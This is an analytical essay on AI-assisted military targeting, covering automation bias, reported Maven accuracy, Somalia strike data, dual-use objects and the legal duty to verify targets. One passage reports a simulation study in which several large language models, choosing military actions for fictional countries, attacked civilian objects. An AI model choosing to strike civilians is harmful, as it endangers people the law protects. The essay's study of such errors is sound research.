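Holbrook and colleagues found much stronger deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, participants briefly saw a series of aerial images marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then tried to remember how one image had been marked and decided whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants could change their decision. When the robot disagreed, they did so in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

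The results probably differ from those of the aircraft task because of what participants could check. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants who doubted the advice could look at the wings and tail again. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of the image to weigh against a confident second opinion. If this explanation is right, an officer with access to the original images should resist a wrong recommendation better than one who sees only a label on a map.

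There is little evidence on serving officers. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They summarise earlier work in which Lushenko and Sparrow asked military participants about their attitudes and found them trusting of AI in principle but conservative about how to use and oversee it. Those answers don't show how the same people would act when they had a queue of targets to review before a deadline.

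Over-reliance can also come from orders. If a procedure requires staff to accept a system's output above a certain score, even an alert reviewer will let its errors through. Kahn and colleagues interpret the Israeli military's use of Lavender this way. They think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds are probably wrong, and point instead to the confidence level that commanders had decided to accept.

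### Why rare errors are hard to catch

In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. A military would not keep a targeting system that performed so badly, so real reviewers must catch errors from a machine that is usually right.

Consistently accurate automation can make human reviewers less vigilant. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Checking feels like wasted effort when the machine has been right for weeks, but users who regularly see it fail have a reason to keep checking.

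Some simple arithmetic shows why even a careful reviewer may give up. Suppose an analyst feels doubtful about 80 per cent of wrong recommendations, and also about 10 per cent of correct ones. If the machine is wrong in 20 of every 100 cases, the analyst will have 24 doubts, of which 16 are justified. If it is wrong in only one case in 100, there will be almost 11 doubts, and on average fewer than one of them will be justified:

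- Machine wrong 20% of the time: 16 ÷ (16 + 8) = 67% of doubts are justified
- Machine wrong 1% of the time: 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 9.9) = 7% of doubts are justified

The analyst's skill is the same in both cases. But with the better machine, 13 out of 14 doubts are unfounded, and an analyst who keeps delaying strikes for no apparent reason may learn to keep quiet. That is dangerous when a mistake could do serious harm. A 7 per cent chance that a building is a school is ample reason to look again, even though the machine is probably right.

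Better software can therefore leave civilians no safer if reviewers stop paying attention. In the example used earlier, a system with a 10 per cent error rate made 1,000 recommendations, and reviewers who caught 80 per cent of the errors let 20 through. If the error rate fell to 2 per cent and reviewers caught nothing, 20 errors would still get through. In practice, reviewers would probably still catch some errors, so the total would fall, but by a smaller proportion than the machine's error rate.

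A lack of feedback makes the problem worse. The researchers knew the correct answer in the aircraft task, but a targeting cell may not learn for months, if ever, that it approved the wrong building. Reviewers who never hear about their mistakes will see every approval as a success for the machine.

The experiments also covered only errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. For example, a planner might run an automated search for schools near a target, get no result and look no further. These errors matter a great deal for civilian buildings because no-strike lists can be incomplete. The aircraft task could not measure them because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

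### How accurate is Maven?

How many errors reviewers need to catch depends on the machine's accuracy, and the public evidence on that is old and inconsistent. The Kyiv Independent attributes the early accuracy figures for tanks given earlier, 60 per cent for Maven and 84 per cent for human analysts, to Bloomberg.

Reported accuracy figures from Maven's first years differ widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the first algorithm, which the Pentagon sent to the Middle East in December 2017, recognised people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy after a week of combat trials. The journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (March 2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), reports that the first generation of models detected objects with less than 30 per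 cent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times with less than 10 per cent.

These numbers can all be true, because accuracy depends on the place, the weather, the sensor and the object. A model that works well over the desert where its developers trained it may fail in a snowy forest. Manson's figures were published most recently but describe the oldest models. None of the figures applies to the version that American forces used in Iran in 2026, which drew on many more kinds of data and several more years of development.

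A single accuracy figure also leaves out the error that matters most to civilians. Software that finds 60 per cent of tanks may also label buses as tanks, and the 60 per cent figure does not measure how often that happens. Suppose a town contains ten tanks and 990 civilian vehicles. If the software finds six of the tanks and mislabels 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles, it will mark about 16 vehicles as tanks, of which about ten are civilian. Reviewers would have to reject most of the marked vehicles, even though the software is right about 99 per cent of the civilian ones.

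Large language models can make a different kind of mistake by recommending a target they have correctly identified as civilian. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose military actions for fictional countries. All three models attacked civilian objects. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so a reviewer could have almost four times as many to catch with one model as with another. Newer models have since replaced all three, and the tested versions were not specially prepared for military work. The simulations had no human reviewers, so they show what errors reviewers might face but not whether reviewers would catch them.

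### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Laboratory tests cannot show whether civilians are safer once a military adopts this software. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) tried to find out by examining American strikes in Somalia. Airwars, a British organisation that tracks civilian harm from air strikes, published the analysis with The Intercept in November 2026.

Manson reports that Maven's computer vision arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before that date with those for the two years after. Airwars relies on local reports of harm and grades them by the strength of the evidence. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, a report counts as "fair" if it comes from two or more credible sources and American forces probably or certainly acted nearby.

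Bot Mutiny reports that Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes in the period before Maven arrived and 153 in the period after. The minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79, and the share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

Most of the increase in deaths reflects the increase in strikes. The minimum toll rose from 0.39 deaths per strike in the first period to 0.52 in the second. At the earlier rate, the second period's 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher toll per strike for about 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly nine of 64 to a little over 30 of 153, but that rise could be chance.

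The rules also changed in March 2017, when President Trump signed a directive designating parts of Somalia as areas of "active hostilities". According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, American forces could previously target suspected members of the armed group Al Shabab only if they threatened the United States. Under the directive, they could kill anyone they judged to be a member, with less coordination between agencies beforehand. Bot Mutiny lists further changes that the investigation acknowledges: the government relaxed a requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and used more private contractors.

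The directive came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period includes about 15 months under the stricter rules and nine under the looser ones. Looser rules would probably lead to more strikes and more civilian deaths with or without AI. Comparing only the months after March 2017 would reduce this problem but leave even fewer strikes to study.

The number of deaths is disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia. Airwars' archived page lists an official count of five deaths and Airwars' own estimate of 91 to 167. The study's two minimum figures add up to 104 deaths in four years, more than Airwars' minimum of 91, so the study must have used a broader or more recent set of reports.

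A convincing study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not. Outsiders cannot do this, because the number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms is classified. Even the military's own records may be incomplete. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that a senior American official boasted that AI had helped identify targets for the February 2024 strikes in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When later asked about this, US Central Command said it "did not know".

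The Somalia figures do not support the claim that Maven reduced civilian deaths, and Shabibi concludes no more than that. The figures also do not show that Maven caused more civilian deaths. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

A machine's detection can lead to a human mistake. During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

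If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat the people in it as a threat. Because people had overlooked the vehicle, Maven's detection gave the commander another decision to make during a raid, with little time to learn who was inside.

### What helps reviewers

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of automation-bias research by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users question the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations are less dependable, since simplistic or hard-to-follow ones can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

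The evidence that training helps is encouraging but indirect. The cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, and they had more education in both AI and military decision-making. To learn whether a course causes the improvement, a military could assign some officers to take it first and others later, and test both groups before the second group starts. The test should also measure algorithm aversion, because a course that taught officers to reject all machine advice would also reduce automation bias.

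Asking reviewers to record a view before they see the recommendation also shows when the machine changed someone's mind. But it does not always prevent them from abandoning correct answers, as many participants did in both the aircraft and the drone experiments after giving their own answer first. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much the order helped.

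Telling reviewers how reliable a system is can help if the information is accurate. The cadets followed advice almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the young people in the public sample responded in nearly the same way to both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the "extensively" tested adviser was wrong just as often as the other one, so the label did not help the cadets tell good advice from bad. A high confidence score on a targeting screen could mislead officers in the same way if the building's record is ten years out of date.

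All these measures depend on the reviewer having evidence to check the machine's advice against. Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder rounds from their measure of automation bias because one feature was hidden in those rounds, so nobody could verify the advice by looking at the image. Even a well-trained analyst is in a similar position with only an old photograph of a building.

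## Dual-use objects and what makes them lawful targets

A reviewer needs to know what the evidence about a building has to prove. The treaties recognise only military objectives and civilian objects. A power station that supplies both homes and a radar site is a civilian object unless it meets the legal test for a military objective. The term "dual-use" describes how people use the station and has no legal effect of its own.

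Hathaway, Khan and Revkin point out in *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War* (2025) that the Pentagon, in its Law of War Manual, agrees on this with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. But the two disagree about which objects pass the test.

### The two-part test

The test comes from the definition in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though it did ratify later agreements on mines and incendiary weapons that repeat the definition word for word. According to the Guide to Humanitarian Law, the official review of NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia also treated the definition as generally accepted.

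To be a lawful target, an object must make an "effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a "definite military advantage" in the "circumstances ruling at the time".

Nature means what the object is. Barracks and weapons stores are military by nature, and that seldom changes. Location covers places that matter because of where they are, such as a mountain pass. Purpose means intended future use, so an army may attack a bridge before enemy tanks reach it. Use means what people do with the object now. A house that fighters are shooting from can be a military objective, but it normally becomes a civilian object again once they leave for good.

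Each of these needs different evidence. A photograph can show where a bridge is but not what the enemy plans to do with it. An attacker who relies on purpose to justify a strike needs evidence of a plan, such as an intercepted order. Otherwise almost every building in a town would qualify as a target, because the enemy could use it.

Destroying an object that contributes to the fighting does not always bring a definite advantage. Suppose an army supplies its front line over a bridge, but a second bridge 200 metres away can carry all of that traffic. Destroying only the first bridge might gain the attacker almost nothing.

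Just Security interprets the test's phrase "circumstances ruling at the time" as requiring an assessment of what the object is at the moment of attack. The fuel depot that switched from serving naval tankers to serving town buses would therefore fail the test, even though the target folder was accurate when analysts wrote it.

### The presumption of civilian use

Under Article 52(3), if it is unclear whether an object "normally dedicated to civilian purposes" is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. The article's examples are places of worship, houses, other dwellings and schools, but the words "such as" leave the list open, so the presumption should also protect a bakery or a clinic.

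It is less clear whether the presumption covers a road bridge or a substation. Civilians may account for most of the traffic or electricity use, but a lawyer could argue that something built to serve everyone is not "dedicated" to civilians. The presumption may therefore be least useful for the objects that most often serve both civilians and the military.

It also depends on someone having a doubt. Just Security describes a working primary school as a clear civilian object. But officers who trust a record that labels the school as part of a naval base may never question whether it is a military target. The separate duty to verify governs how much checking they must do before they can trust the record.

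### From the Gulf War to the Islamic State

In the Yale Law Journal, Hathaway, Khan and Revkin argue that the idea of dual-use objects has weakened the distinction between military and civilian. They trace the term's use in targeting to a 1990 guide by W. Hays Parks, an American military lawyer, who considered such objects lawful targets and placed most of the responsibility for civilian deaths on the defender.

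In 1991, the American-led coalition bombed Iraq's bridges, electrical network, oil facilities and broadcasting sites. NATO attacked power plants and railway bridges in Bosnia, and in 1999 it gradually widened its targets in Yugoslavia to include utilities and fertiliser factories. When some allies questioned the legality of these attacks, the United States set up its own approval process. American forces attacked Iraq's power distribution network in 2003. From 2014 they bombed banks, cash stores and oil tankers that financed the Islamic State.

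Hathaway and colleagues call this a "ratchet effect", in which each war's targets become a precedent for the next. The pattern is real, but it does not prove that the term "dual-use" caused the strikes. Armies attacked power plants and factories in both world wars, before anyone used the term in this way. Hathaway and colleagues also accept that many objects now called dual-use have long been lawful targets.

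In March 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders over attacks on Ukraine's electrical grid. American officials had also condemned those attacks, although under the Pentagon's manual power stations generally qualify as military objectives in wartime. The two positions are compatible if the objection is to the amount of civilian harm. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, cited "excessive collateral damage" when he called the attacks a war crime.

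### What American forces hit in Iraq and Syria

Hathaway and colleagues drew their main evidence from the coalition's press releases from October 2014 to December 2018 on its campaign against the Islamic State. These contained 9,611 entries describing 32,376 targets. They used software to extract the words for each target, then sorted them by hand into one purely military category and 14 dual-use ones, including homes, oil facilities, transport and vehicles.

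Military personnel, equipment and facilities were the most common targets. In both Mosul and Raqqa, the group's Iraqi and Syrian capitals, vehicles were the most common dual-use category, followed by transport infrastructure. The releases did not mention hospitals, schools or religious sites, even though other evidence showed that strikes had hit them.

The count therefore misses many shared objects. If a release described a hospital as an "ISIS headquarters", the researchers recorded it as a military target. The method can also overcount, because it treated an "ISIS vehicle" as dual-use even if only fighters drove it. The figures reflect the kinds of object the coalition said it attacked, so they don't show how many of those objects civilians were using at the time.

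The stronger evidence comes from particular sites. Khan sued the Pentagon for more than 1,300 of its assessments of alleged civilian casualties and visited many of the places they described. The records often identified only the military use:

- In December 2015 the coalition released a video of a strike on a "factory" for car bombs in Qayyarah, Iraq. The Islamic State did store explosives there, but the compound was also the town's main water-treatment plant and was still working. The coalition first denied hitting it, because its log gave a single location for a group of strikes.
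- In April 2015 the coalition struck the Mosul electricity department's complex, which it had classified as "single use", and killed at least 18 civilians. It twice rejected reports of civilian casualties before accepting them.
- In April 2017 the coalition struck a suspected weapons factory near Tal Afar that it knew had once been a wheat mill. Three civilians died. A source later said the Islamic State also used the mill to distribute food rations to civilians.

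The coalition had a military reason for each attack, and at Qayyarah the reason was correct. But its records left out the civilian use.

Relying on a target database to assess a strike afterwards can hide the same mistake. Local reports said that a March 2017 strike in west Mosul had hit an emergency hospital. Assessors dismissed the claim after checking the buildings against the military's main target database. Residents were turning houses into clinics at the time, and the assessment does not mention checking whether the database included these clinics.

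These cases show how the errors happen but not how often. The military wrote an assessment only after someone alleged civilian harm, and Khan could not visit a random sample of all the strikes.

### The remedy and the opposing case

Hathaway and Revkin propose that the United States collect much better information on how civilians use possible targets. The military could draw on household surveys, satellite images, aid organisations and local reporting, and could estimate what would happen if a town lost its bridge or water plant for months. They also want governments and the ICRC to clarify that, legally, the loss of an object's civilian use counts as harm, that foreseeable indirect and cumulative effects count too, and that supporting the enemy's economy does not make an object a military objective. Khan, as a journalist, took no part in the recommendations.

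The United States rejects the last of these. Its manual allows attacks on "war-sustaining" objects, which help pay for a war without contributing directly to the fighting. For example, the Islamic State sold oil and spent the money on its forces. Under the American view, a well could be a target even if none of its oil reached a military vehicle.

Supporters of this view have some precedents. During the American Civil War, the Union destroyed Confederate cotton because cotton exports paid for weapons. In 2005 a claims commission upheld an Ethiopian attack on an Eritrean power station, partly because of the station's economic importance. British, French and Russian leaders justified attacks on the Islamic State's oil by pointing to the money it raised. Supporters argue that the second part of the Article 52 test prevents abuse, because the attacker must expect a definite military advantage.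 That would limit attacks to sources of income that the enemy cannot easily replace, where the attacker can trace the income to military action.

Most governments and experts consider the link between revenue and military action too remote to make the source of the revenue a lawful target. Groups of specialists writing manuals on war at sea, in the air and in cyberspace rejected the American view. Several NATO members refused to attack Afghan poppy production, although drug money financed the insurgency. The main objection is that any business that pays tax helps to fund an army, so the American argument could extend to the whole economy. Tracing the money would limit this, but few target folders are likely to contain the necessary financial records.

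There is also a practical argument for allowing attacks on shared objects. If any civilian use protected a building, armed groups would have even more reason to hide among civilians. An American government review of the 1999 Yugoslavia campaign concluded that early limits on striking roads, bridges and fuel stores had unnecessarily prolonged it. Prolonging a war can also kill civilians. However, this argument does not justify ignoring an object's civilian use when deciding whether to attack it.

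### Does the civilian function count?

Once a dual-use object qualifies as a military objective, an attack on it must still be proportionate. Everyone agrees that expected civilian deaths and injuries count in judging proportionality, but they disagree about whether the loss of the object itself counts too.

Suppose an armed group stores weapons in one apartment of a 30-apartment building. In the American and Israeli view, the whole building becomes a military objective, so its destruction is not "damage to civilian objects". If every resident leaves after a warning, the expected civilian harm from destroying the building could be close to zero, even though 29 families lose their homes. Under the opposing view, the attacker must weigh the loss of those 29 homes against the value of destroying the weapons.

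The American and Israeli view follows from treating every object as entirely military or entirely civilian. Critics object that this lets a commander disregard a major civilian function because of a minor military one. Israeli commanders say they try to spare the parts of a building the enemy is not using, but Hathaway and colleagues doubt that this works in crowded cities.

International judges disagreed about the destruction of the Old Bridge in Mostar, Bosnia. In 2013 a trial court found that Croatian forces had acted disproportionately when they destroyed it. The bridge was a lawful target, but losing it cut Muslim residents off from food and medicine. In 2017 an appeals court overturned the conviction on this point because it found that military necessity justified the attack.

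The two views differ less over a substation. The Pentagon's manual excludes remote effects, such as lost jobs, but includes a connected hospital's loss of power. In 2022 the United States also joined a political declaration promising to consider the reasonably foreseeable indirect effects of attacks in populated areas. By May 2025, 88 countries had endorsed it.

Before attacking a substation, planners often have days or months to find out whether a hospital it supplies has a generator, enough fuel or patients on ventilators. Some lawyers object that a commander cannot be expected to know these things, which is a fair point about a sudden attack. Better information would help even if the United States never changed its interpretation of the law, because commanders can weigh the harm from a power cut only if they know about it.

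### Two different mistakes

A military can mistake a purely civilian object for a military one, as happened at the school in Minab. It can also correctly identify an object's military use but underrate its civilian use, as happened at the Qayyarah water plant.

To avoid misidentifying a building, a reviewer has to ask what it is and who uses it now. Recent images of children in a playground could have exposed the mistake at Minab. A working school with no military use is not a lawful target, so there is no need to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage of striking it.

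Recognising an underrated civilian role takes different knowledge from confirming a military one. At Qayyarah, a drone video, an informant and an intercepted call might all have correctly confirmed that the compound held explosives without revealing how many people drank the water. The planners needed someone who knew the water system, because more sources on the military use would only have made them more confident.

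Before a January 2017 strike in west Mosul, analysts believed that only Islamic State fighters used the target building. When they saw three children on its roof, they reclassified it as a weapons factory that civilians also used, and judged that its military value justified the possible deaths of the children. Khan later found that it was a civilian home. Seeing the children gave the analysts reason to question whether Islamic State used the building at all, but they only revised their estimate of civilian harm.

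### What to establish for each object

A report to the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent (2019) stresses that civilians and fighters are intermingled in cities and that urban infrastructure is connected in complicated ways. The facts relevant to the legal tests therefore depend on the object. The table applies these tests to five examples.

| Object | Facts to establish | How fast they change | Sources that could show them |
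|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Whether enemy forces cross it or plan to; what other crossings exist; who needs it for food, work or medical care; whether it carries pipes or cables | Military traffic: hours. Civilian dependence: at once, if another bridge falls | Recent images and video; intercepted orders; residents; city engineers; aid organisations |
| Substation | Which military sites, hospitals and water pumps it supplies; whether they have backup power; how long repairs would take | Physical connections: months or years. Power routing: minutes. Backup fuel: hours or days | Grid plans; utility staff; night-time satellite images; hospitals and water companies |
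| Telephone exchange | Whether military messages pass through it and could take another route; whether emergency calls depend on it | Equipment: months. Message routing: seconds | Intercepted signals; network measurements; operators' records; technicians |
| Commercial data centre | Whether it runs military software now; whether copies run elsewhere; which hospitals, banks and public services rely on it | Contracts: months. Software location: minutes or less | Contracts; operators' records; network measurements; cyber intelligence; customers |
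| Hospital said to hide fighters | What the fighters do there and in which part; how many patients and staff remain; whether the attacker has given a warning and time to comply | Hours | Recent video; intercepted messages; witnesses; medical staff; health organisations |

Photographs are most useful for the bridge, where a column of tanks is visible from above. They show little about how a data centre is being used, because the building looks the same whether its computers are processing drone footage or hospital records. Even an image taken an hour ago might not show whether the data centre is being used for military purposes.

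The civilian importance of an object can also rise during a campaign. The coalition destroyed all five major bridges in Mosul to stop the Islamic State from moving fighters and supplies. Their destruction also helped trap civilians in the west of the city during the final months of the battle. An assessment of the fifth bridge that assumed the other four were open would have badly understated the harm to civilians.

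A telephone exchange may no longer serve civilians. The Islamic State banned civilians from using phones and the internet and took over communication sites for itself, so a reviewer who assumed that every exchange served the public could overestimate the harm of attacking one. But attacks on media sites in the Islamic State-held Syrian town of Mayadin in June 2017 still killed 12 civilians, because the sites stood among shops and other businesses.

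The data centre is the least settled example. Governments disagree about whether data can be an "object" under the law of war, although a building full of computers clearly is one. A data centre's military use may also be public knowledge. The US Justice Department argued in court that xAI's data centres supported military operations, and an enemy could cite such a statement to justify an attack. The statement alone would not prove that a particular building was running military software on the day of the attack, or that destroying it would bring a definite advantage. Satellites raise a similar problem, and the ICRC warns that essential civilian services increasingly depend on them.

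Hospitals have extra protection, which the ICRC (2017) traces back to the Geneva Convention of 1864. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, a civilian hospital loses this protection only if someone uses it for acts harmful to the enemy that fall outside its humanitarian work. Even then, the attacker must first give a warning and, where appropriate, a reasonable time to comply. Treating wounded fighters and keeping small arms taken from patients do not count as harmful acts, so a photograph of rifles in a storeroom does not by itself show that a hospital has lost its protection.

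The war in Gaza shows how hard it is to resolve such claims from outside. By early May 2025 the World Health Organization had counted 686 attacks on health facilities in Gaza, with damage to at least 33 of its 36 hospitals. Israel said that Hamas was using medical sites for military purposes. The Associated Press found that Israel had presented little or no evidence of a significant Hamas presence in the cases the AP investigated, and in May 2025 Sky News published an analysis contradicting Israel's evidence for another strike. Israel may hold intelligence that it has not released. But even good evidence of a command post in a hospital would not establish how many patients were there, which would require another source.

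AI could help with parts of this work. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (Vestner, 2025) argues that AI will make some of the vaguer elements of targeting law more objective. For example, software could estimate how many homes and clinics would lose power if a substation failed. The estimate would depend on an accurate map of the grid, and a person would still have to judge whether the military gain justified the harm.

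## The legal duty to verify a target

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires the people who plan an attack or decide to launch it to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and not a civilian object or something with special protection. This duty applies to every attack, so a planner may not trust a target record simply because nobody has questioned it.

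The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a similar duty under customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states. Voss (2025), an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, notes this in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (international humanitarian law, or the law of war). The protocol does not specify how much checking is feasible or how sure the attacker must be afterwards.

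### What makes a check feasible

Lawyers usually take "feasible" to mean practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military needs. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, interprets this to mean that an attacker must take a precaution if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. Few rules of war allow such a comparison. An army may skip a check on a suspected barracks if the military disadvantage would be too great, but it may never deliberately bomb a school for that reason.

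The drawbacks of further checking depend partly on time. An attacker loses little by waiting for a clear satellite image if the fuel depot in the port town will still be there next week, but could lose the whole advantage if the depot is about to refuel warships that sail tonight. Checking can also be dangerous, since a crew that flies low for a better look may be shot down. Some facts cannot be checked, because photographs do not show what is happening inside a building.

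The means available to verify a target depend on earlier choices about what intelligence to collect. Voss explains that every military wants more intelligence than it can collect, and that in a large war many requests go unanswered. Commanders decide what to collect first, and their priority questions rarely concern civilian objects. A check on a school can be impossible today because of the priorities commanders set last month.

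The duty falls on staff who plan an attack as well as on the commander who approves it. Some states wanted to narrow this group, and Switzerland made a reservation limiting these obligations to commanding officers at battalion level and above, according to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Sanremo Roundtable Principle Precaution* (2021). The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol, which Voss quotes, accepts that commanders cannot know every target personally. But they remain responsible, and they must ask for more information if they have even a slight doubt. They must also make "a serious check of its accuracy".

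If software helped produce the information about a target, the duty to verify may also cover the software. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that commanders must assess the reliability of the AI system as well as the target. Having a person at the end of the process is not enough if an unreliable system has filtered what that person sees.

### The review of NATO's 1999 bombing

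The *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000) gave an influential account of the duty. A committee wrote it to advise the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) on whether to investigate NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The report called the obligation "high but not absolute". Commanders must set up an effective intelligence system to collect and evaluate information about potential targets, and must direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets properly during operations. Within those limits, commanders and aircrews have some discretion over which resources to use.

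The committee added that a small number of failures does not prove that precautions are generally inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of cases. This standard is reasonable for judging a whole system, but it allows many mistakes in a large campaign. If 99 per cent of the 13,000 targets that the United States reported striking in Iran had been correct, 130 would still have been wrong. High overall accuracy can also hide a high error rate in one group of targets, such as sites whose records nobody has updated for ten years.

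The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows that an elaborate review can fail. The intended target was a Yugoslav agency that bought military equipment. An American intelligence officer had its street address and tried to find the building using three maps, none of which showed the agency or the embassy's current location. The officer estimated the position with a land navigation technique that was too imprecise for bombing, and mistakenly placed the agency at the embassy's location. NATO aircraft bombed the embassy on 7 May 1999, killing three people and injuring about 15.

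Several offices had reviewed the target without noticing the error. They checked its coordinates against databases that lacked the embassy's correct location and against information that an analyst had entered for this same target. The committee called this a "circular process" that left the system open to "a single point of data base failure". Late in the process another intelligence officer began to suspect a mistake, but the warning did not reach the senior managers who might have stopped the strike.

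### Wolf's three stages

Wolf divides AI-assisted targeting into the stages of legal qualification, classification, and identification and location. A mistake at any stage can lead to an attack on civilians, so Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers all of them. Otherwise an army could meet the duty by carefully establishing that a factory was military, even if it then ordered its pilots to bomb from so high that they hit a similar civilian factory instead. Wolf mostly discusses the targeting of people, but the same stages apply to buildings. The paper uses the reported operation of Lavender as an illustration, without assuming that the reports are true.

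Legal qualification means deciding which people or objects, or which classes of them, are lawful targets. A lawyer might decide, for example, that the enemy navy's fuel stores qualify. Wolf sees few signs that states plan to give AI this task, and no indication that Lavender performed it. The necessary precautions are therefore the same as in any other attack. They still matter, because if a lawyer wrongly decided that every petrol station was a military objective, software that identified petrol stations accurately could still select unlawful targets.

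AI is used mainly to classify particular people or objects as targets or non-targets. One precaution is to choose the classification method that makes fewer mistakes, which may be a slower one that relies on people alone. However, Wolf sees no inherent reason why AI must misclassify more civilians.

Another precaution concerns the features that the software looks for. Some are facts that make an object a lawful target, such as naval tankers filling up at the depot. Others are proxies that only tend to accompany those facts, such as a high fence or a nearby pier. A uniform is an excellent proxy for army membership in a conventional war. Changing phones often, which Israel reportedly used as a sign of membership in an armed group, is a weak one.

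Software can combine weak proxies into a stronger one. In Wolf's hypothetical example, a person who shows all ten of a system's features has a 90 per cent chance of being a target, but with only nine the chance may fall to 80 or 75 per cent. Requiring all ten features protects civilians but misses many real targets, while a lower threshold finds more real targets but also wrongly identifies more civilians as targets. The commander has to choose a threshold, and cannot do so sensibly without knowing how often the system is wrong.

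Wolf therefore treats measuring the false positive rate as the first precaution. A false positive is a civilian or civilian object that the system labels as a target. The rate also helps show which further precautions are feasible. If 200 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, halving the rate removes 100 mistakes. If only ten are wrong, halving it removes five, and a long delay to achieve this is harder to justify.

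A person then reviews the software's proposals, and can do so in two ways. In a plausibility test, the reviewer looks at some of the data the software used and asks whether the result seems right. Alternatively, the reviewer can check a feature the software has not used, as officers reportedly did when they confirmed that Lavender's targets were male. For the depot, if the software had relied on the database alone, a reviewer might obtain last week's satellite image. Only new information of this kind can reveal that the buses have replaced the tankers. Checking new information takes longer, and it may lead the reviewer to reject some real targets.

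In the last stage, the attacker finds the target and confirms its identity. Another reported Israeli system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted operators when someone on the target list arrived home. If such a system tracks a phone, it can mistake a relative carrying the phone for the target. The precautions resemble those for classification, such as requiring a closer match between a face and the stored pictures. For a building, the attacker must confirm that the coordinates belong to the right one, the step that failed in the Belgrade strike. Better coordinates would not correct a classification error, such as recording a school as part of a naval base.

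Wolf does not specify an error rate low enough for a commander to rely on a machine. The machine's output can support an attack if the system and its human reviewers together distinguish targets from civilians well enough to meet the law's minimum standard. An extremely high rate of uncorrected errors could make the method indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. The error rate must also come from cases like the one being decided, because a rate measured on last month's records is a poor guide to errors in records that are ten years old.

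### What intelligence can establish

Voss is more concerned with the evidence that reaches the commander. Each kind of intelligence has a weakness. An image captures one moment, an intercepted call reveals only what the speaker believes, an informant may lie, and an enemy can plant false material online. Analysts compensate by combining different kinds of intelligence. For instance, if they detect what may be a military radar signal, they can request an image of the same place, which might also show an apartment block next door.

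Voss recommends verifying a target by collecting more intelligence, particularly of a different kind from what the analysts already have. Analysts should also consider what else the object could be and look for evidence for or against that explanation. Voss would compare the target with no-strike lists and review approved targets at reasonable intervals, since a building's use may have changed. Voss presents these steps as good practice and notes that Article 57 does not specify any particular check.

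More intelligence does not help if analysts fit all of it to the same mistaken idea. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The strike team had told the authorising officer that it was "beyond reasonably certain" it had found the right vehicle. The team relied on the vehicle's description, route and starting point, among other intelligence. The driver was an aid worker. A US Air Force review listed confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief, among several causes.

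### How certain an attacker must be

No version of the duty requires an attacker to always be right. Under the British manual, commanders who make reasonable efforts to gather intelligence, review it and conclude in good faith that a target is military do not automatically break the law if they are wrong. American officers often say "reasonably certain", while the US manual refers to good-faith judgement. Voss reads the US manual as requiring that judgement to be reasonable as well as sincere, but acknowledges that others think its wording could make the test entirely subjective.

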